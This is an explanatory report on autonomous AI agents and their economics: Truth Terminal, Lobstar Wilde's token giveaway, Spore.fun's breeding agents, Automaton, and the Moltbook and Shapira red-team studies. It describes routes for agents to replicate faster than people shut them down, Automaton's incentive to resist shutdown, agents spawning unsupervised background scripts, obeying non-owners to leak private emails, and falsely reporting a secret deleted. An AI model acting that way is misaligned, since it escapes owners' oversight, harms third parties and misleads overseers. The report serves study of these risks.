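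The foundation planned to keep about 0.5% of all GOAT for the long term. If it still held that share in August 2026, the holding was worth roughly $70,000, down from almost $7 million at the November 2024 price. The change in legal form moved control from one person to several people, not to the agent.

### ElizaOS and Virtuals

Truth Terminal took Ayrey months of conversations and a training run. Two projects soon made it possible to copy the pattern in an afternoon.

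ElizaOS is free software for building agents. A developer writes a character file, which does the same job as OpenClaw's SOUL.md, and adds ready-made connections to X, chat servers and crypto wallets. Its makers first called their project ai16z, a pun on the name of Andreessen's firm. On Virtuals Protocol, someone who creates an agent can also create a token for it and receive some of the trading fees. The person who writes the agent's personality can therefore profit directly from the attention it gets, without needing a stranger to supply the coin, as happened with Truth Terminal.

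In early January 2025, traders valued the main token of each project at more than $1 billion. These values reflect excitement, not how many agents were doing useful work or acting alone. The number of agents launched is also a poor guide, because a person can launch one with a name, a picture and a paragraph describing its personality, then never run it again. The projects' own contributors acknowledged that few of these agents acted alone. Some developers tried more ambitious things with ElizaOS, though, including Spore.fun, whose agents were supposed to breed.

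### Lobstar Wilde

Truth Terminal could not lose its money by mistake, because it could reach its wallet only through Ayrey. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, released an agent that could use its wallet without going through anyone. He built the agent, Lobstar Wilde, with OpenClaw, and on 20 February gave it $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Its task was to turn this into $1 million and make no mistakes. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, it also had an X account, web search and access to trading services, and could rewrite the files that defined its identity. Pash wrote that developers should give agents desires and a personality, and avoid telling them what not to do.

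Lobstar Wilde is named after Oscar Wilde, whose story "The Model Millionaire" is about a man who gives his last coin to a beggar and learns that the beggar is a rich baron. Strangers created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet and arranged for it to receive trading fees. Like the man in the story, the agent was soon giving money away. It regularly sent small amounts to people who asked for help, usually with an insult.

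On 22 February a user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent sent him every LOBSTAR token it had, about 52.4 million. It then posted that it had meant to give a beggar four dollars and had never laughed so hard in its three days alive.

Pash traced the error to a crash. One of the agent's tools had a name longer than the software allowed, which ended the session before the program could save the conversation to memory. When Pash restarted the agent, it still had its persona file and long-term notes, but no record of the wallet's balance or the strangers' gift, because those facts were recorded only in the lost transcript.

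pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash's own account, explains the next step. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR to give away, as it remembered doing before, but it checked its balance after the purchase instead of before. It found 52 million tokens, took them for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

In another explanation, which ForkLog reported, an X user called Branch said the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth roughly 4 SOL, but misread a number in the trading software's output and sent 52.439 million. Pash's version is more convincing because the agent emptied its wallet, and under Branch's theory the intended amount would have had the same digits as the full balance only by coincidence. The agent seems to have understood the request, although OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*,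 an entry in a database of AI incidents with a summary written by an AI, says that it did not. A payment size limit written into the program would have stopped the transfer whatever the cause.

### Was it worth $250,000, $441,000 or $40,000?

ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000 at the time of the transfer, which matches the "quarter million dollars" in the agent's own post. News of the mistake then drove up the price, and the tokens were soon worth about $440,000. SolanaFloor's figure of $441,000 for the time of the transfer looks like this later value. Treasure David sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes and received around $40,000.

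He got so little because few people were ready to buy. Memecoins often trade through a pool, a shared pot containing *x* tokens and *y* dollars' worth of another currency. The listed price is *y*/*x*. When someone sells *s* tokens, a common rule keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so the seller receives

*ys* / (*x* + *s*).

In an invented pool of 10 million tokens and $48,000, the listed price is 0.48 cents, so 52.4 million tokens appear to be worth about $251,500. Selling them all brings in $48,000 × 52.4 / 62.4, or about $40,300, and lowers the price by 97%. The seller could never have taken out more than the $48,000 in the pool. In the real sale, other people were trading at the same time, but each token he sold still lowered the price of the next.

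The headlines about a lost fortune therefore describe money that nobody could have withdrawn. Pash had not paid for the tokens either, since nearly all of them were a gift. Within a day of the transfer, people had traded about $42 million worth of LOBSTAR, and the agent was handing out tokens worth around $500 to people who wrote poems or threw stones into rivers. By the end of the weekend, trading fees and renewed interest had reportedly raised the value of its wallet above $300,000, more than it held before the mistake.

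Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The result was consistent with one, and the blockchain doesn't record the reason for the transfer. But Pash's explanation is detailed and technically plausible, and a forgotten balance is a common kind of failure for a program that relies on notes for memory.

The two agents differed most in who could move the money.

| | Truth Terminal, 2024 | Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 |
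|---|---|---|
| Goal | Post, spread its ideas and raise money; no end point | Turn $50,000 into $1 million; no deadline |
| Money | Ayrey held the wallet and made every transfer | The agent could trade and send tokens itself |
| Accounts | Ayrey held the log-ins | Pash supplied an X account for the agent to use |
| Approval | Ayrey chose among the model's drafts | None for the transfer that emptied the token holdings |
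| Off-switch | Ayrey could shut it down | Pash could stop it, and restarted it after the crash |

Both made most of their money through their fame. ForkLog mentions another agent that was also told to make $1 million, which ran on OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot. Kevin Xu, the head of a company called Alpha AI, gave it the goal and a portfolio. It produced 25 strategies and more than 3,000 reports, and lost all the money.

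Agents without an audience may ask for money. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that Futurism's journalists received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands, most of them offering articles or other services for a fee. One agent, called Yun, had a profile picture that looked like a child and wrote that finding work was "a survival mechanic for me", because every action used up its computing budget. It was trying to earn its first $20, but after 26 days it had received no orders.

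## Can a released agent run without its maker, pay its costs and copy itself?

Yun still ran on a budget that someone else had supplied. Several developers have tried to build agents that keep their own accounts, pay their own bills and start copies of themselves without human help. Qu and colleagues call an agent that fully achieves this a self-sovereign agent, which they define as a persistent AI system that acquires the resources it needs and keeps operating without ongoing human participation.

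Qu and colleagues divide the route to this into four levels. The table applies them to Jonas's agent, Pip.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it would mean for Pip |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks, using a sponsor's money, accounts and computing | Pip stops when Jonas stops paying for the server |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn enough to cover its costs | Pip pays the bill, but the hosting company can still close its server |
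| 3. Replicating | Start copies elsewhere faster than people shut them down | Closing one server leaves other Pips running |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and adopt changes to its own methods and code | When a website bans the Pips, they find other work |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, such as a day, at least equals its costs:

*E*[*R*] ≥ *C*(model) + *C*(tools) + *C*(server) + *C*(fees) + *C*(retries)

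The last two terms are crypto transaction fees and the money wasted on failed attempts. Suppose Pip spends $6 a day on model calls, $1 on tools, $2 on its server, 20 cents on fees and 80 cents on retries, for a total of $10. If it earns $9 a day, it loses $1 a day, and Jonas's original $500 will keep it running for another 500 days. An agent can therefore run for a long time without being self-funding, especially if strangers have given it a large sum in memecoins.

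### TEE_HEE's week of independence

In October 2024, developers from the AI company Nous Research and the crypto research group Flashbots released TEE_HEE, an agent meant to run on its own, on X. It posted every 30 minutes and could send and receive ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Nous Research's account of the project starts from the problem that Truth Terminal's followers had to take Ayrey's word for what the model had written. A promise to stay out of the account would not have solved this, because people cannot choose to forget a password they have seen.

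The developers ran the agent's program and memory inside a secure enclave, where the program created new passwords and a wallet key without revealing them to anyone. The hardware then issued a certificate containing the software's fingerprint and the name of the X account. The program could obtain this certificate only after taking over the account. The announcement linked to the code and the measurement at the end, but three other places where it should have linked to the evidence still read "TODO", which made it harder to check the certificate against the published code.

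This was a stronger guarantee than Ayrey could offer, but it covered only who controlled the account and the wallet, so a program that posted random text every half-hour could have earned the same certificate.

The language model ran outside the enclave. TEE_HEE's program sent requests to OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to various models, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter could in principle have changed the replies or cut the agent off without changing the certificate. The agent also ran on a single machine, which the developers could unplug.

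Seven days after launch, the program was due to reveal the account credentials to its human administrator, who could then recover the account or give it to another AI. This was a sensible safety measure by Nous Research, but it limited the agent's exclusive ownership to a week.

TEE_HEE did not show that an agent could support itself either. Nous Research described a wallet but no income.

### How Spore.fun's agents were supposed to breed

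Spore.fun combined secure enclaves with memecoins. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out enclave computing for crypto, launched it on 25 December 2024 as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". They built the agents with ElizaOS and gave them the following life cycle.

1. A new agent creates a memecoin on pump.fun and posts on X to attract buyers.
2. It pays Phala for its computing out of the money it has raised.
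3. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the agent may reproduce. The program copies its settings, changes some of them at random, such as how often it posts, and starts one or more children with their own wallets and coins.
4. If the coin misses that threshold within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down and its remaining money goes into a common fund.

All the agents used the same language model, so a child differed from its parent only in its settings and the memories it later collected.

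In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the project as an experiment in artificial life. Earlier digital organisms had evolved in closed simulations and stopped producing anything new once they had adapted to everything the simulation offered. Hu and Rong wanted to know whether contact with real markets and people would prevent this. Between January and April 2025 they collected 17,214 posts by the original Spore.fun agent, all but 946 of them replies. They also traced the agents' coins on the Solana blockchain and held two hour-long interviews with core developers.

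This gives them good evidence about what the original agent posted, but weaker evidence about its descendants. They took the descendants' family tree from a fan wiki, and the people they interviewed have a stake in the project. They also repeat the false claim that Truth Terminal issued the GOAT token itself.

The first children, Adam and Eve, attracted buyers almost as soon as their coins existed. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that both coins took in large sums. But the wallets that paid for new launches were public, and traders called snipers watched them. On pump.fun, a coin starts very cheap and its price rises with each purchase. Snipers bought a child's coin in the same batch of transactions that created it, which left ordinary buyers with higher prices and the child with little support.

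The developers responded by having a parent launch seven candidate coins and keep the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained that this was a "pre-announced rug", meaning that the project openly planned to abandon coins people might have paid for. In the next version, the agent tried candidates until one attracted buying that looked natural, and only then published its address. Hu and Rong compare this to an arms race between predators and prey, but they concede that the experiment was compromised because people wrote the defences instead of the agents evolving them.

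The agents saved every reply and mention to memory, where it could influence later posts, so trolls repeated an insult until an agent started using it.

Hu and Rong give more weight to a disagreement between Adam and Eve, which had identical code. A developer suggested adding "community DNA", or traits proposed by the public, to their children. Adam posted that it wanted no features for human interaction in its bloodline, while Eve welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong call this "emergent self-determination", although they explain that both posts were model outputs shaped by different memories, and that nobody could reproduce the disagreement.

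Adam and Eve may have disagreed by chance rather than because their memories differed. If a model accepted such a proposal half the time, two identical copies would disagree half the time. The agents had only given opinions, but Tong then made these the rules for their descendants. Adam's would launch their coins without protection from snipers, and Eve's would accept human proposals and pay their parents a share of the profits.

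### Why the family died out

The number of agents rose quickly and then collapsed.

| Generation | Agents | Children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

If each agent makes *m* copies of itself on average, *N* agents will produce about *N* × *m* copies in the next generation and *N* × *m*² in the one after. At *m* = 0.25, four agents produce an average of one copy in the next generation and 0.25 in the one after. If *m* stays below one, the population will eventually die out, however large it is at the start.

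The average for the whole family, 13 children among 14 agents or 0.93 each, would misleadingly suggest that the family almost sustained itself. Every family with a single founder has one fewer child than it has members, so any that dies out with 14 members has the same average. The fall from 3 to 0.67 to 0.25 children per agent is more informative, though with so few agents, one popular coin could have changed it considerably.

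Level 3 in Qu and colleagues' scheme uses the same arithmetic. Its condition is λ(spawn) > λ(takedown), which means that copies must start new ones at a faster rate than people shut them down. Suppose each copy of Pip starts a new one every ten days on average. If people shut each copy down after an average of 20 days, it leaves two successors and the Pips multiply, but if they shut it down after five days, it leaves an average of half a successor and the Pips disappear.

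Spore.fun's agents needed a coin valued at $500,000 to reproduce, so they depended on traders' enthusiasm for memecoins. That enthusiasm faded in early 2025, and nobody had to track the agents down to stop them. Hu and Rong found that hype affected the agents' success more than any trait in their code. This makes Spore.fun a poor test of whether agents can evolve useful skills, since a child agent with better settings could still fail because it launched when hype was low.

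Hu and Rong's account of the first generation contradicts itself. They write that snipers wiped out "Generation 1", but they also report that the original agent was the only one still alive on 18 May 2025, when its coin had a market value of $1.1 million and its wallet held about $114,000. Adam and Eve were the second generation, so the original agent was the only member of the first. Most likely, the paper uses "generation" in two senses. The passage about snipers goes on to discuss a "Generation 2 patch" and a "Generation 3 solution", which are versions of the method for launching coins. On that reading, the snipers defeated the first launch method, the original agent survived, and all 13 of its descendants died.

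The founder is the best candidate so far for an agent that could cover its own costs. At $10 a day, $114,000 would last 31 years if the agent could spend all of it. But the money came from people speculating on its coin, as Truth Terminal's did. Hu and Rong do not publish the agent's income and expenses.

The agents depended on their makers, who repaired the launch method when it failed and kept a kill switch that could end any agent. The enclave protected an agent's secrets from its makers, but X could still stop the agent from posting. In April 2025, X introduced a rule against inauthentic accounts.

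### Automaton

On 17 February 2026, about 14 months after Spore.fun's launch, Sigil Wen announced on X that he had built the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Wen holds a Thiel Fellowship, a grant for young people who skip or leave university, and runs a project called Conway Research. His software, Automaton, is free to download. Bankless (2026) points out that its main components already existed, including crypto wallets for agents and OpenClaw's heartbeat. Wen's contribution was to combine them under the rule that an agent keeps running only if it earns enough to cover its costs.

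Conway Research's *Automaton* describes how such an agent works. A person gives the agent a name, a "genesis prompt", or first instruction, and a crypto address that identifies its creator. The program generates a wallet and starts the usual loop of calling the model and running tools. Each call includes the agent's current balance. While it has plenty of money, the agent uses one of the best models and wakes often. When funds run low, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks. Close to zero, it makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of income, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

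An Automaton can buy services through x402, a payment standard for software. The agent requests something from a server, which replies with a price. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment in a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to keep a constant value, usually one dollar. The server checks the payment and delivers the service. The agent doesn't need a bank card or a person's approval for the purchase.

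The agent can also rewrite its own code and its SOUL.md file. If it does well, it can rent another virtual machine, put money in a new wallet, write a genesis prompt and start a child agent.

Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) warns that making an agent's survival depend on its balance may encourage it to avoid shutdown and hold on to resources, whatever its task. The savings plan adds another problem, because an Automaton is under the most pressure to get money when it can least afford a good model to judge which ways of doing so are acceptable.

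Three built-in laws, which every child agent inherits, are supposed to deal with this. The first forbids harm, including fraud and breaking into other systems, and takes priority over survival. The second requires the agent to earn its living through honest work, without spam or scams. The third forbids deception and gives the creator full rights to inspect the agent, but the agent must not obey strangers.

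Conway Research calls the laws immutable because the program stops a running agent from editing them. But they are soft constraints, like those in any persona file. They don't bind the agent's creator, because the software's licence allows anyone to change the software before starting an agent.

### Buterin's objection and Wen's defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen on 19 February, "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes his main complaint, that Automaton lengthened the "feedback distance" between humans and AI. Jonas can correct a bad post within minutes if he reads Pip's posts as they appear. If he only checks the wallet once a month, Pip may produce spam all month while a healthy balance makes it look successful. Buterin argued that lengthening this distance produces worthless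 content today, but with much more powerful AI it would increase the risk of an irreversible disaster for humanity.

Buterin also rejected Wen's claim that the agents were sovereign. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports that he pointed out their dependence on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought Wen was encouraging people to ignore their dependence on powerful companies, and that this was the attitude Ethereum existed to oppose.

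Both complaints are fair. Automaton's reliance on two companies makes it less independent than Wen advertised, but it also lets those companies stop an agent that its creator has forgotten about. If Wen removed this reliance, Buterin's worry about an irreversible outcome would become more serious.

Wen made his own safety argument in an interview published the same day, though not in reply to Buterin. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he thought it better to develop such agents openly, where a community could watch them evolve, than privately. He expected agents to outnumber people eventually.

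Openness helps outsiders find flaws in the software, but it does much less to show them what thousands of separately owned agents are doing with it. Wen's argument also assumes that someone would build these agents anyway. That may be true, but he was making them much easier to build.

Some people in crypto defended the attempt. *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (Nancy, 2026) quotes Nader Dabit, a former head of developer relations at Eigen Labs, as saying that the industry needed more experiments of this kind, even if Automaton failed.

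### Has any agent paid its own way?

Within days of the launch, Automaton had more than 18,000 registered agents, according to Nancy. As with GOAT, the attention had produced money before anyone knew whether the agents could earn any. Fans had created a memecoin called CONWAY, whose market value briefly exceeded $11 million. Its promoters claimed that some trading fees would go to Wen, whose indirect interactions with the coin added to the excitement.

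Wen's description of the launch suggests that the agents could not pay their own costs, at least at first. He said that he loaded $1,000 of server credits at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards trying to keep up. If 18,000 agents shared $1,000, each would get less than six cents, so the credits could run out quickly without any agent doing much, though TBPN Digest treats their rapid use as a sign of demand. More importantly, Wen was paying, which put the agents he funded at level 1 in Qu and colleagues' terms.

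Wen was vague about which agents made money, saying that a successful one would keep its strategy secret, as a human trader would. Keeping the strategy secret is reasonable, but an agent could publish its income and costs without revealing the strategy, and its wallet is already public.

*Surviving as an AI Agent* is a post presented as a first-hand report by Fortune Cat, an agent that had run on Wen's servers for more than 230 hours and had about $7.61 in credits left. A person could have written the post. The agent's starting balance is unknown, so the credits could have been left over from earnings or from a gift.

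An operator in Poland ran a clearer test with a different agent, described in *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a post on the fundraising site Manifund. The operator gave the agent a server and 21.5 USDC, a stablecoin worth a dollar per coin, and told it to pay for itself. After a month, it had 22.61 USDC. The operator took this figure from the blockchain, after once finding an error in the project's spreadsheet.

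The agent had therefore made $1.11, while the server cost about $10 a day, or $300 for the month. It would have needed about 270 times that income to cover the server alone. The operator puts the shortfall at 125 times, which does not fit these figures. The agent had entered 50 bounties, which are tasks with a prize attached, without a rejection, and had won two of them, one against 128 people. But it never found a customer of its own, and the operator wrote that "nobody is buying."

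Qu and colleagues cite a more encouraging case, in which a developer's agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model whose maker advertises a running cost of about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would make a small profit, but no agent is known to have had both. The income figure comes from the developer's own LinkedIn post, and at about ten cents per post, a change in the publishing platform's rules could erase the profit.

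They offer several reasons why agents struggle to support themselves. Small mistakes build up over a long job, attempts at self-improvement can damage existing skills, and most tests measure whether an agent completes a task but not what it spent. In one 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, the best agents completed only 2.5% to a professional standard. That number is now outdated because agents have improved greatly in 2026. The Polish operator's experience suggests that better work alone may not be enough, because an agent also has to find someone who wants to pay for it.

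Qu and colleagues expect this obstacle to weaken. They argue that an agent could support itself with one narrow, profitable trade, even if it didn't earn money every day, and that the cost of running a model keeps falling. That argument makes a self-funding agent plausible, but competitors would have the same falling costs and could drive down the price of whatever the agent sold.

### Copying a page of text is easier than copying a model

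*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, argues that an agent like those on OpenClaw can copy itself much more easily than a model can steal its own weights, the huge file of numbers that training produces. The files that make the agent distinctive, such as its persona and notes, come to about 50 KB of text. The rest of the program is free to download, and the agent can keep renting its model from a provider. For years, people who worried about self-replicating AI had mostly imagined a model stealing its weights.

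A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 TB, or 20 million times as much as the text. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the model would take more than nine days to upload, and the text would take 0.04 seconds. A copied model would also need expensive specialised hardware, whereas a small rented server can run the agent's program.

Suppose Jonas tells his AI agent, Pip, to start a copy of itself on another server using his hosting account. Current models can do this, and it is harmless as long as Jonas knows about both servers. It becomes a problem if he forgets about the copy, or if Pip starts more copies with money Jonas doesn't control.

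These copies are easy to make because they don't include the model, but that means the model's provider could cut them all off, as OpenAI could have done with ChaosGPT. They could move to another provider or to a model that anyone can download, but a different model might interpret the same persona file differently or be worse at the job. Copying text also brings in no money, so two Pips that each lose $10 a day will use up the same funds twice as fast as one.

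*Personality Self-Replicators* acknowledges much of this and compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses, which are costly but do not threaten civilisation. The essay's main concern is evolution. An agent can change its own files, so copies will vary, and the ones best at spreading will become more common even if nobody intended it. The essay urges companies to prepare before this begins, since stopping a few copies would be much easier than stopping a population that had already adapted to attempts to shut it down.

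Spore.fun is the closest thing to a trial of this idea. Its agents also inherited small text files, with random changes and strong selection, and they lasted five generations. The comparison is imperfect because, under Spore.fun's rules, an agent could reproduce only if it had a coin worth $500,000. An unsupervised agent would need only enough money for another server, and some hosting companies offer small ones free.

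The essay was partly a response to Moltbunker, a project advertised as a network where agents could run copies of themselves outside any person's control. The essay describes the project as a likely crypto scam.

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI needs to replicate itself. It mainly concerns models that copy their own weights, but it also covers agents that copy only their program and keep calling a provider's model. It scores each ability, such as obtaining resources, separately, which is useful because an agent may be able to set up a server but not pay for it. *Personality Self-Replicators* proposes further tests of whether an agent can keep a copy running for a week, and how often it would try to copy itself without being told to. The institute's December 2025 update to RepliBench covers models from the third quarter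 of that year, before OpenClaw became popular, so its scores probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

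## What changed when OpenClaw gave thousands of people agents that keep running?

In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, spent a weekend using Claude Code to build ClawdBot, a program that connected WhatsApp to an AI agent on his own computer. According to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic raised concerns about its trademark, so Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. Within weeks, the paper reports, it had more than 179,000 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and volunteers had written over 5,700 add-ons, called skills, which teach an agent to do a particular job.

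O'Reilly compares the excitement about OpenClaw to the excitement when AutoGPT arrived in April 2023. Both programs run a model in a loop, but an AutoGPT agent worked only while its program was open, usually with its user watching. OpenClaw runs in the background as long as the computer is on. Its owner sends it messages through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or another chat app, and a scheduler wakes it even when nobody has sent a message.

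OpenClaw agents also keep notes from one session to the next. According to *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), an agent on a personal computer can by default reach all the owner's files, stored passwords and services. It can also rewrite SOUL.md, the file that describes its persona. OpenClaw's template for that file includes the line "This file is yours to evolve", along with an instruction to tell the user about any change. The template also includes an instruction to check before doing anything in public that nobody requested, but an owner can delete it.

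### One wake-up, step by step

Suppose Jonas moves Pip to OpenClaw. Before going to bed, he writes a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md, with two items: answer replies to Pip's posts, and look for ways to gain followers. OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat* explains what the program does at 3 a.m.

1. The timer runs out. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. The program checks whether Jonas has limited Pip to certain hours and whether another job is running. If the checklist is blank, it skips the wake-up to save money.
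2. The program sends the model Pip's instruction files and the conversation so far, along with a standard message. The message tells the model to follow the checklist strictly and not to revive old tasks.
3. The model requests a tool, such as one that fetches new replies, and the usual loop begins. Pip might publish three answers and add a line to its daily log.
4. The model finishes with either a code word, which the program discards, or a message for Jonas.
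5. The program delivers the message if Jonas has chosen somewhere to send it. By default, it doesn't send it anywhere. Pip then waits until 3:30.

An agent on the default settings can therefore act 48 times a day without ever contacting its owner. This suits people who don't want their phone buzzing all night, but it means Jonas will only find out what Pip has done if he checks.

He may notice the bill first. A wake-up that includes a long conversation uses about 100,000 tokens, or 4.8 million a day, even if Pip finds nothing to do. Starting without the earlier conversation reduces this to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per wake-up.

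Maria could instead give the same software a checklist of tasks such as looking for urgent email and reminding her of tomorrow's meetings. She would then have an assistant that runs all day, but she wouldn't have released an agent.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

On 28 January 2026, Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit where agents post and humans are only supposed to watch. He said his OpenClaw agent had built it without any human-written code.

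An agent joins by installing Moltbook's skill. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the skill has the agent add a checklist item to fetch and follow a file of instructions from Moltbook's server if 30 minutes have passed since its last visit. Whoever runs the site can therefore change what agents do on their next visit without asking the agents' owners.

Moltbook soon claimed to have 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz then found that anyone on the internet could read and alter the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held 1.5 million agent keys but only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each.

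That average is probably far above what a typical owner had. Registering an agent took a single request to the server, and the site didn't limit how many agents a person could register. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, according to Weidener and colleagues. A handful of people doing this could account for most of the 1.5 million, even if nearly everyone else had only one or two agents. Moltbook also had no way to check that an account belonged to an AI. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted by Fortune (2026), concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

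Later researchers counted accounts that had been active. The table compares Wiz's totals with counts by Li; Zerhoudi and colleagues; Garcia (2026, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*); and Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*).

| Measure | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents, early February | 1.5 million | Wiz |
| Human owners of those agents | 17,000 | Wiz |
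| Accounts that had written something by 10 February | 55,932 | Li |
| Accounts that had written a post by 9 March | 120,811 | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
| Agents verified by a human, May | Over 200,000 | Wilson and colleagues |
| Active agents, in a paper revised in October | About 185,000 | Garcia |

Fewer than 4% of the claimed agents had written anything in the first two weeks, though the site kept growing after that. To verify an agent, its owner has to confirm an email address and post on X, so someone made some effort for each of the 200,000 verified agents. But one person can verify several agents, and none of these later counts measures how many people were involved.

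### Did people drive 54% of the activity?

Among Moltbook accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 54.8% as human-influenced because they posted at irregular times. Li could not classify accounts with fewer posts, which made up 82% of those that had written anything. A circulating estimate that people drove 54% of the activity on Moltbook probably misreports this finding, which is a share of accounts, not activity.

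The difference matters because the accounts Li classified as autonomous posted more often, with a median of 11.3 posts a day compared with 5.0 for the human-influenced accounts. If these medians were averages, the autonomous accounts would have written about 39% of the two groups' posts while making up 22% of their accounts.

Comments are harder to interpret. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four to one person running a script, although the comments were varied enough to suggest several people. A script that floods a forum runs automatically, but it is not an autonomous agent. The four accounts may have written as little as 3% of all comments on the site, because Li's full dataset contained only 11.6%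 of the comments posted.

The method has a more basic problem, which is that it relies on scheduled agents posting at regular intervals. Weidener and colleagues cite a study by Eziz that looked for the four-hour rhythm Moltbook's instructions should have produced at the time and did not reliably find it. The 54% figure is therefore not a good estimate of the share of accounts or activity that people drove.

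### What the agents did by themselves

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median post on Moltbook received its first comment within 55 seconds, but 91.4% of authors never returned to a thread they had started. On Reddit, original posters take part in roughly 30–40% of their own threads. Of 6.7 million comments on Moltbook, only 1,084 received any downvotes. 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their own profile.

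This looks like software working through a checklist of reading the feed, leaving a comment and moving on. A person who had planted a provocative post would be more likely to come back to see the reaction. So the agents may have written much of Moltbook without anyone prompting each post, while showing little sign of pursuing any goal there.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) similarly reports that, over time, agents barely adapted to one another, feedback did not improve their posts, and no lasting leaders emerged. Garcia did find that attention on Moltbook follows some of the same statistical patterns as on human sites, with a few posts getting most of it and interest fading over time. But a feed that shows popular posts to more readers could produce such patterns without any real conversation.

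Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University tested what shaped the agents' behaviour by running 13 of their own on Moltbook for a week. Each had about 400 sessions, or one every 25 minutes. Nine used the same model, and four of those had specially written persona files. Oracle, which was instructed to speak rarely, averaged 9 words per post or comment. Explainer averaged 261, and the agent with OpenClaw's standard persona averaged 92. When the researchers kept the standard persona and tried four other models, the averages ranged from 96 to 216 words.

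The researchers concluded that the persona file mattered most. The design somewhat favoured this result, because they told the persona agents to act according to SOUL.md when waking them, but left out that instruction when comparing models. They also tested only one agent per setting. Even so, a 28-fold difference in length between agents running the same model is hard to dismiss. The researchers stopped their agents from editing their own persona files, to avoid the kind of drift they associated with MJ Rathbun, an agent that attacked a software volunteer.

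### Twenty researchers against six agents

Members of the Bau Lab at Northeastern University and their collaborators (Shapira et al.) ran six OpenClaw agents themselves, so they could tell who prompted the agents' posts, which researchers cannot do from posts alone. They gave the agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

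People initiated most of what the agents did. The agents hardly ever broke a large goal into steps, wrote them into their checklists and worked through them at successive wake-ups, though in principle they could have. Instead, they asked their owners for detailed instructions. One agent, Ash, did this even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling was partly to blame, because until a software update on 10 February, timed tasks often failed to start. But even after the update, the researchers never saw an agent work through a large goal this way without explicit instructions.

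Shapira and colleagues write that setting up email took significant human help, though they also say one agent completed a setup after hours of trial and error. The lab's introductory web page gives a more exciting account, with the line "Nobody told them how" after its description of the agents installing an email system.

Even the researchers misjudged what they were watching. An owner panicked and took down an agent called Flux, which seemed to be stuck in an endless exchange with other agents. In fact, a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the exchange going. The team then tried to produce a real loop by telling Flux and another agent, Ash, to answer each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and designed a protocol for coordinating agents. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, less than a single wake-up uses when an agent has a long history,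 so the token use would not have alerted anyone.

Smaller requests can also keep an agent running indefinitely, even when nobody has given it an open-ended goal. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, it started two background scripts that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete.

Many of the other failures came from agents obeying people who did not own them:

- A researcher invented an urgent problem and got Ash to hand over a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him.
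- Jarvis refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but passed on the whole email that contained it, along with bank details.
- Another researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so, with her approval, it reset its email program and lost access to its own mail. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the email company's server.
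- Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate, until Ash had deleted names from its notes and agreed to leave the chat server. A message from its owner was enough to make it stay.

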